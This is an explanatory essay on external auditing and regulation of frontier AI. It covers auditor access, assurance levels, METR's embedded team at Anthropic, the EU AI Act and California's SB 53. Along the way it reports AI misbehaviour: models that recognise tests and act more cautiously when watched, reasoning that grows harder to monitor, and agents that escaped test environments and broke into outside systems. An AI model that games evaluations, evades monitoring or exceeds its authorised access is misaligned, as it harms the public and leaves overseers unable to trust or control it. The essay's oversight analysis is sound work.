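The easiest part of the banking system to copy is confidential disclosure to supervisors, which falls between a bank's internal records and what it publishes. Supervisors can read a validator's criticisms without publishing them, and some examiners work on site at the largest banks all year. Anthropic has compared outside evaluators embedded in AI companies to these resident examiners.

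## What external auditors need to see

Regulators, hospitals and others rely on an external auditor's statements, such as "we found no sign that the company withheld failed tests", without being able to check them. The auditor therefore needs evidence of who ran each of the company's tests, which version of the model they tested, and what happened to the unpublished results.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Most outside assessments fall short of this because they rely on public information and products anyone can use. Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and might gain work if audits became routine.

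An auditor also needs a precise claim to check, and companies don't always provide one. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about the danger of losing control of AI are still too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, would rather outsiders form hypotheses about what could go wrong and look for evidence about each, as scientists do. For now, auditors probably have to both check companies' claims and investigate risks themselves. Investigating requires wider access than checking claims, because nobody knows at the outset which records will matter.

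### What each kind of access rules out

Suppose a company reports that its model gave no dangerous answers to 3,000 questions about doses. The report could be accurate and still mislead if the questions were easy, the tested model differed from the released one, the model recognised the test, or the company ran the test many times and published the best result.

An auditor with API access to the model can send new questions, which addresses the worry that the company picked easy ones. If the auditor can also switch the filter off, comparing results with and without it shows how much of the safety comes from the filter. This access doesn't show whether the public gets the same model. To check that, auditors can develop a statistical signature of the model, for example by sending the same prompts to the audited and released versions and comparing the patterns of answers.

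Reasoning traces are the text a model writes before it answers. A trace might show that the chatbot withheld a dangerous dose because it recognised that it was being tested. If so, its refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond to a real parent.

Reasoning traces are becoming less useful for telling whether a model has recognised who is asking. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment that the non-profit lab Transluce reported in August 2026. The researchers changed only the identity of the person asking. The effects were small on average, but a model that believed it was dealing with an employee of an AI lab tended to answer more cautiously and to reason at greater length and more critically. Some traces from older models showed that the model had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is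 no longer visible in newer models and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

To a model, auditors look a lot like lab employees, particularly if they work in a lab's offices on its computers. If the model is more careful with them than with the public, their findings will be too optimistic. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it's being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

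An auditor can use both methods and can also repeat Transluce's experiment on the model under audit. Suppose the model gives 20 dangerous answers in 10,000 when the user appears to be a safety researcher, and 60 in 10,000 when the user appears to be a worried parent. Parents need the second figure, and the auditor learns that undisguised tests may understate the rate of dangerous answers by a factor of three.

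With access to a model's weights and internal activity, an auditor can check the model without relying on what it writes. The auditor can look for signs that the model has recognised a test, or retrain it slightly to see whether a skill that seemed absent comes back. Anthropic's 43% figure for Mythos 5.2's recognition of tests came from this kind of analysis, and an outsider with only a programming interface could not have reproduced it. Methods for reading internals are still imperfect, so finding no sign of a hidden ability is evidence against one but doesn't rule it out.

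External auditors need the company's records because examining the model can't reveal that the company ran its test eighteen times and published only the one pass. These records include logs of every run, minutes of release decisions, incident reports and accounts of how the company used its computing power. The computing accounts can also expose a training run that nobody mentioned. Sometimes records show how little evidence supports a verdict. METR noted in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the verdict on automated research rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the relevant tests had become saturated.

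Documents contain only what somebody chose to write down, so auditors also need to talk to staff. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that access to people matters most. An engineer can explain in five minutes which approval step everybody skips when a deadline is close. Working alongside staff also lets auditors run other kinds of test. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several novel vulnerabilities.

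Extra access lowers the chance that an unsafe model gets a favourable report. Under the selective reporting described earlier, 60% of unsafe models got one, so a reader who began 90% sure that a model was safe could become only 93.4% sure. Suppose an auditor with access to the model would catch half of those unsafe models, and one who also had the records would catch half of the rest. If safe models still pass as often as before, the share of unsafe models that get a favourable report falls to 30% and then 15%, and the reader's confidence rises to 96.6% and then 98.3%. The records add less if they mostly expose models that the auditor's own tests would have caught anyway. An auditor who can already run thousands of tests should therefore usually ask for the records before asking to run thousands more.

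Companies have good reasons to limit auditors' access, since auditors can leak secrets or have them stolen. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

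Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could handle the most sensitive material at the company's premises or on monitored company devices. They also want to prevent the company from observing the tests, so that it can't train its models to pass them. These goals are hard to combine, because a company that monitors the device an auditor uses can presumably see the test questions.

### Four levels of assurance

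Auditors can report the same finding after very different amounts of work, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels grade how much an auditor verified and how much the auditor took on the company's word. They measure confidence in a finding rather than safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The costs below are rough estimates, and the last column gives the outlook as of January 2026.

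| Level | Time and cost | What auditors verify | What they take on trust | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Whether standard tests reveal dangerous abilities; whether policies and documents have glaring gaps | Most of what the company says about itself | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | A sample of the company's own tests and release decisions; whether the audited model is the one in use | That the sample is representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
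| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every important part of the safety case; all major training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That the company isn't hiding even small training runs or unprotected systems | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

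AAL-1 and AAL-2 are mainly good for finding mistakes. AAL-3 catches most concealment, but someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy that sceptic. It borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties and would involve unannounced inspections, several audit teams with no shared dependencies, and bounties for whistleblowers. Both AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on large investments soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

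Anthropic's missing classifiers illustrate the difference between the levels. An AAL-1 auditor would have tested the main product, found that the classifiers worked and accepted the company's statement that they ran everywhere. An AAL-2 auditor looks at samples. If a company has 20 routes to its models and the auditor picks five at random, there is a 25% chance of including the one faulty route. If the company suggests the five, the chance may be close to zero even if everyone is honest, because nobody thinks of the contractors' platform as a risk. An AAL-3 auditor can examine any system and monitors them all continuously, so would probably have found the fault within weeks.

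Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when a sound finding about one system misleads people about the whole company. This is why they want auditors to study companies rather than models. It is also a reason to print the assurance level beside the conclusion, since a reader who sees only "the classifiers work" will assume that someone checked them all.

### When a finding expires

After an audit, a company can relax a filter on its AI product, connect a new tool or direct some users to a different model. Any of these changes could make an accurate finding wrong within days.

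For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people access the model. If one of these changes materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor has done another review. For the chatbot, a certificate might cover one version of the model with one version of the filter, for adults who use the app in English, and expire after six months even if nothing changes.

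Auditors should recheck each part of the company as often as it changes. Reviewing governance once or twice a year may be enough, but a release or a serious incident needs its own review, and only automated monitoring can keep up with settings that change daily. Deciding which changes count is the hard part. Financial auditors have agreed rules about how large an error must be to matter, but AI auditors have no consensus on, for example, how much more capable a model must become before an old finding no longer applies.

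Audit findings can become outdated quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR published it on 5 November, nearly four months later and four days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. The review is still useful for judging whether Anthropic tends to assess itself too generously, but a customer deciding about Mythos 5.2 needed a newer one.

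### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an outside assessment of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. It expected this limitation to change substantially within months.

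Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve that report, which was a clear improvement on some earlier arrangements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

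Other terms, which METR describes openly, were weaker. A company could leave at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have told anyone. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. A company with an alarming private report has the most reason to leave, but readers can't treat a withdrawal as a warning sign if they don't know it happened.

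The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted these changes in the report only when it subjectively judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note.

METR also admits that its need for good relationships with the companies shaped its judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and in some cases "refrained from making an unflattering claim" that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and each omission may well have been trivial. But if readers know that an auditor leaves out some criticism, they learn less when they find none, even about a company that did nothing wrong. The lack of comparisons also makes the report less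 useful to a business choosing between two suppliers.

Admitting these compromises makes METR more credible. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably true as long as nobody requires the company to have an auditor.

### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies to verify the slowdown. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access".

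Six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools much as its own staff do, and Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Some of the work had begun earlier. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

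This was close to AAL-2 as Brundage and colleagues define it, involving months of work, interviews and internal data. It covered only one question about Anthropic, so it can't support a general statement that the company is safe.

METR took no payment for the study. Anthropic gave it free credits for running models, and METR used the credits mostly for data analysis.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but the company can remove information from them. According to Amodei, Anthropic may redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic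 had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

These terms are better for readers than those of the Frontier Risk Report. The arrangement is public, so people would probably notice if it ended, and METR can say when a redaction matters without needing the company's agreement.

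Anthropic's evaluators include METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would be especially useful if Anthropic replaced one evaluator with another, because the new evaluator could check whether earlier results still held.

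### What audit reports leave out

Readers can judge an audit only if the report describes how the auditors worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, and scored each from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly it covered nine items. The scores measure only what a report discloses, so a team that said it had no independent review could get full marks for that item.

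The reports scored highest on describing their limitations (an average of 1.30) and what they had evaluated (1.25). They scored lowest on access and resources (0.35) and on integrity (0.15), which covers how the company or institution chose the evaluators and who paid them. No report scored above 1 on either of these two items. Thirteen of the 20 gave no information about access, and 17 gave none about selection and payment. Twelve mentioned the evaluators' expertise, but only three mentioned their background.

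Outside evaluators did no better than developers on integrity. All seven reports in the sample by METR, Apollo Research and government AI institutes scored zero. If an outside team reported finding no dangerous ability, readers could not tell from the report whether the team depended on the developer for future work. METR has since improved on some of these points. Its 2026 reviews open with a summary of redactions, and its reports describe its access in some detail.

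Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card" that would supply the missing information, as a separate document or as part of an existing report. Besides access, selection and payment, the card would state any assumptions behind the tests and any changes that would make the findings obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning or a new use for the system. An auditor could fit most of this on one page. Confidentiality might be a reason to omit a description of internal systems, but it is a poor reason to omit who paid for the audit.

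### Capture, staffing and revocable access

Critics of the METR arrangement think a good audit card would not be enough. Chiodo expects auditors with badges and desks to join staff for Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No" and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. The rules for accountants would generally treat auditors as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they audit, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under such rules.

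METR is financially more independent than most auditors. It accepts no funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers, whereas an accounting firm may get up to 10% or 15% of its fees from one client before the rules treat its independence as threatened. But METR needs access and free tokens from the companies it assesses, and its own account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that this dependence affects its choices. Brundage and colleagues warn of the same effect among paid auditors, who may fear losing future work or access even if their fee doesn't depend on the result.

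METR's record since then is evidence against complete capture. In its November review, written while its staff had deep access, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The finding was unwelcome shortly before a major release, but it was fairly easy to publish because METR agreed with the main conclusion and the finding didn't require Anthropic to stop anything. Publishing a finding that ought to delay a valuable model would be a much harder test of METR's independence.

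Banks and accountants reduce capture through measures such as public registers of conflicts of interest and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and clients. Long waiting periods are difficult in a field with so few experts, so Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of AI companies serve as specialists on an audit but not lead it. A company could also rotate embedded auditors every year, though each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

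Staffing may be the harder problem. The study of AI's effect on Anthropic's research took about 28 weeks of one person's time. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, who work on several companies as well as on their own research. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists, such as biologists or security testers, and take responsibility for the whole audit. Anthropic's use of several evaluators partly matches this proposal, but somebody would still have to combine their findings. Auditors don't have to repeat all of a company's work, since a well-chosen sample can reveal a great deal, but choosing it well requires much of the expertise Chiodo describes.

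The critics also worry about redaction. Edwards expects decisions about it to be political and commercial rather than technical, and Chiodo thinks that a company which reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game". Cotra responds to concerns about friendly auditors by saying that they should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then judge the auditors as well as the company, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator. Publication is the best protection available, but it doesn't help with evidence that stays private. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic dealt with one of the most important questions about frontier AI, and readers had to trust METR's judgement on most of the evidence that mattered.

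Gyges's complaint that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has is harder to answer. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Public attention would make doing so embarrassing, which gives METR some protection. But Anthropic could let the arrangement lapse quietly at the end of a project, or replace a critical auditor with a more agreeable one and still keep its pledge under the White House accord.

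A company would find it harder to withdraw an auditor's access if their contract were published, ran for a fixed term, and required an explanation for ending it early. Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a government-backed body that could inspect auditors' work and revoke their accreditation. Auditors would still need someone other than the company to guarantee their access, as the law does in banking.

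## What regulators require, and what they receive that the public does not

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had the legal power to require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents or open the model to inspection. Auditors must negotiate for that access. California can't require it either, but it receives regular summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, which European law may not cover. Developers don't need approval from either regulator before releasing a frontier model, whereas the riskiest medical devices need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Most of the two regulators' decisions therefore come when the model is already in use.

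### Complying, intervening and writing the next rule

A regulator decides whether a company complied with the law by comparing what the company promised with what it did. If a company promises in its safety framework to run a filter on all public traffic, the regulator needs settings and logs rather than test scores, as Anthropic's missing classifiers showed.

A regulator deciding whether to intervene needs recent evidence, because the decision depends on what will happen next. Suppose a new jailbreak produces 20 dangerous answers on its first day, and the daily number doubles every two days. A rough report two days later would be more useful than an excellent one after fifteen days, because the regulator could act when there are 40 dangerous answers a day instead of about 3,600.

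A regulator needs comparable information from many companies to write the next rule, including information about incidents that did no harm. If five companies each have one agent escape from a test environment in a year, each company may blame bad luck. Someone who reads all five reports can see that the test environments have a common weakness.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed dividing such information by recipient. Only governments would receive details of current and upcoming training runs, because these are commercially sensitive. Risk assessments, safeguards, incidents and near misses would also go to independent experts and to other developers that submitted their own reports. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, accept that the categories overlap. For example, a new way of training a model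 to behave well is both a safeguard that every company should copy and a trade secret. Under European and Californian law, most of the sensitive reports go only to governments, so competitors have no legal right to information about each other's near misses.

### What the AI Act requires companies to write down

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

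The Code of Practice turns these duties into specific documents. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must show some other way of complying. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, with boxes beside each item for the AI Office, the national authorities and downstream providers (the companies that build on the model). Here are a few rows, with the wording shortened.

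| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design of the training process | Yes | Yes | No |
| Methods for detecting bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

The authorities get their items only on request, while downstream providers get theirs automatically. A "Yes" under "AI Office" therefore means that the company must have the information ready, though the Office may never have read it. The row on bias is harder to defend, because a firm that wants to screen job applicants with the model has at least as much use for that information as the AI Office does.

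The form records facts about a model but contains no argument that the model is safe. For models with systemic risk, companies that have signed the Code make that argument in a Safety and Security Model Report, which they send to the AI Office by the time of release. In some cases, a company can send an interim version and finish the report within 15 business days. The report describes the model, the risks, the tests and the safeguards. The company must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, how large a safety margin it left, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would stop being true. It must include reports by independent evaluators or justify not using any.

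The company must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can use these to check some of the grading itself, though five examples will usually miss a rare fault. If a crashed tool spoiled 20% of a test's runs, five random examples would have a 67% chance of including at least one spoiled run (1 − 0.8^5). If it spoiled only 2%, the chance would fall to about 10%.

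Companies update the Model Report when something undermines their justification, and at least every six months for their most capable models. They also send the AI Office their full safety frameworks. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summaries can leave out anything that would weaken a company's safeguards or reveal commercially sensitive information. The Model Report is the closest thing to a safety case that any frontier regulator receives, but the company writes it.

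### Articles 91 to 93

The AI Act lets the Commission check that account and act on what it finds. Under Article 91, the Commission can request documents and other information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The EU's Scientific Panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation by sending an alert, which needs a simple majority of its members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the start of these powers as the end of the grace period.

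The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets the Commission, during an inspection, ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Access can include everything the company's own employees have, and more. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would trace its evaluators' actions, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. Private auditors who work on a company's monitored devices have no such protection.

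When it appoints outside experts, the Commission must consider their ties to AI companies, including any contract in at least the previous twelve months. The rule is sensible, but it could count against many of the most experienced evaluators, because they gained their experience by working with those companies. A provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons.

The Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings, if it makes a preliminary finding of a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious harm. Much of the evidence would stay confidential, as it does in bank supervision. Even the accused company may see some unredacted documents only through outside lawyers and experts who have agreed not to pass them on.

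### The first four months

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. His firm represents model providers in the EU, and he found the "Simple request for information" less simple than its title might suggest. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties.

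Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the news site Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had asked companies how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect another one, and then a fine.

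The requests came a few weeks after two security incidents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also got into the systems of three outside organisations without authorisation. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

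A Commission spokesman had warned on 11 September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting questions to the two companies. The Commission has apparently not yet ordered an evaluation under Article 92, recalled a model or fined anyone. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, although two or three new models can come out in that time.

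Critics say the regulator is understaffed as well as slow. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, so 36 people working 46 weeks a year could do about 59 such studies (36 × 46 / 28). If the rules cover ten companies, that is roughly six studies per company per year, assuming the unit does nothing else. This is enough to investigate serious suspicions but not nearly enough to monitor every company continuously.

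### Does the law cover a model that is still in testing?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this puts the incident outside the Commission's authority. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) attributes this limit to the Act's drafters, who had finished products in mind and made most duties apply only once a model is on the market.

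The Commission could reply that the Code's commitment on serious incidents applies across a model's entire lifecycle, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out, and that a company that has signed the Code has accepted this. But the Code exists to show compliance with the Act, so it probably can't extend the Act to models that the Act excludes. The exclusion also makes little sense in terms of risk, because developers switch safeguards off for some tests, and a model without them can do more damage than the same model on sale.

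A second gap is that the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent's failed attempt to break into a system has none of these consequences. A company following the Code must report within two days if its model is involved in a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Commission published a reporting template for serious incidents in November 2025.

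OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but not an earlier incident, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers disclosed the earlier incident in September, and the Commission then confirmed it had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the allegation.

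OpenAI may have been right that the law didn't require a report. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The agents targeted RubyGems in May, two months before the bigger attack on Hugging Face. If a regulator had known about the May incident, it could have asked how OpenAI was isolating its agents early enough for the problem to be fixed. Kolt and colleagues wanted companies to report near misses for this reason, and the next version of the Code should probably require it.

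### What California publishes and what it keeps

California's SB 53 relies much more on publication. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework covering its thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators, internal governance and protection of unreleased weights. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report with basic facts about the model, a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement in them. The system card can serve as this report.

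Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and they must report critical safety incidents to it. Both kinds of document are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator who later obtains that text can check whether the stated reason was true.

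| Document | What the regulator receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU framework and Model Report | The full text | A summary, where systemic risk makes it necessary |
| EU serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days | Nothing by right |
| California framework and transparency report | The published version | The same, with redactions explained |
| California internal-use risks | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Nothing |
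| California critical incidents | A report within 15 days | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |

A company in California must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to a guide to the law by the security firm ObjectSecurity.

The AI Office receives much more than the European public does, while California residents can see most of what their state government receives. California's approach lets journalists and researchers do some of the checking, but only from redacted text. The AI Office can read everything, but few outsiders can tell whether it has reviewed the material carefully.

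California's definition of a critical incident is narrow too. A loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack apparently hurt nobody, but it would still count if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could dispute nearly every part of that test.

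New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and puts a new oversight office inside the state's financial regulator, which already has experience examining companies that hold secrets. Like California's law, it doesn't require an outside audit. Illinois's law relies on yearly third-party audits and covers the development of models as well as their deployment, according to Huxiu.

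An audit gives the state an account from someone outside the company who has seen the records, which neither a framework nor a transparency report can provide. Its value depends on how much the auditor verifies. A yearly audit would also have trouble keeping up with Anthropic, which released Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November.

### Trust but verify

Lawmakers risk locking in rules that don't work if they regulate AI early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California's SB 53 responds to this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies then verify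 their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which SB 53 largely followed.

So far, California's SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) also notes that the law has no dedicated regulator and does not require independent audits.

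California's penalties, at most $1 million per violation, are too small to make up for this. If a false statement has a 10% chance of coming to light, the expected fine is at most $100,000, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every minute. In the EU, the same company could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Executives in California have more reason to fear bad publicity than the fine, but bad publicity also depends on somebody finding out.

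Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some of them now have a direct interest in the outcome, because one writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer works at the Office of Emergency Services. Their argument is more convincing for a state deciding what rule to write next than for one that must quickly decide whether a model is too dangerous to leave in use, because California's law gives officials no power to inspect the model.

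### Results without the choices behind them

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that even a regulator with full access can miss the judgements behind a safety verdict about what "safe" means, what makes a test conclusive and when to stop testing. Companies report methods and results but don't have to identify these as judgements, so nobody can easily contest them.

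Her first example comes from the system card for GPT-6 Astra. A model that refuses a dangerous task may be unable to do it or merely unwilling, and OpenAI decided to count refusals as successes. In the earlier example of 100 practice tasks in biology, a model solved 40 and refused 25. Its score is 40% if refusals count as failures, 53% if the testers leave them out (40 of 75) and 65% if they count as successes. If the company's threshold is 50%, the model crosses it unless refusals count as failures. OpenAI chose the cautious option and disclosed it. Martino Lena objects only that the card presents a decision about which error to prefer as if it were part of the method.

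Her other examples are harder to settle with better science. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment and promising that it would not let the reasoning get any harder to monitor. More testing might measure the change more precisely, but it couldn't determine how much is acceptable. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before release, and a few days later promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Either decision could have been made for safety, for commercial reasons or under pressure.

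Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the steps in a model's life at which a company has to make a judgement of this kind. Companies would record what they decided at each step and on what principle. They would be free to decide as they liked, but the Office could compare their decisions and ask a company that differed from the rest to explain why. The Code already requires companies to justify the level of risk they accept, but it lets them decide how much explanation is enough, and many smaller choices go unrecorded.

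There is a good case for leaving these choices to companies. The field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, and Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room for experiments that fixed technical requirements would prevent. A rule written in 2025 might well have required a score on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned a few months later. Martino Lena also opposes fixed standards, so the disagreement is about whether companies should also decide which of their choices to reveal. Letting them decide this is much harder to defend, since a company has the least reason to mention the choices that helped its model pass.

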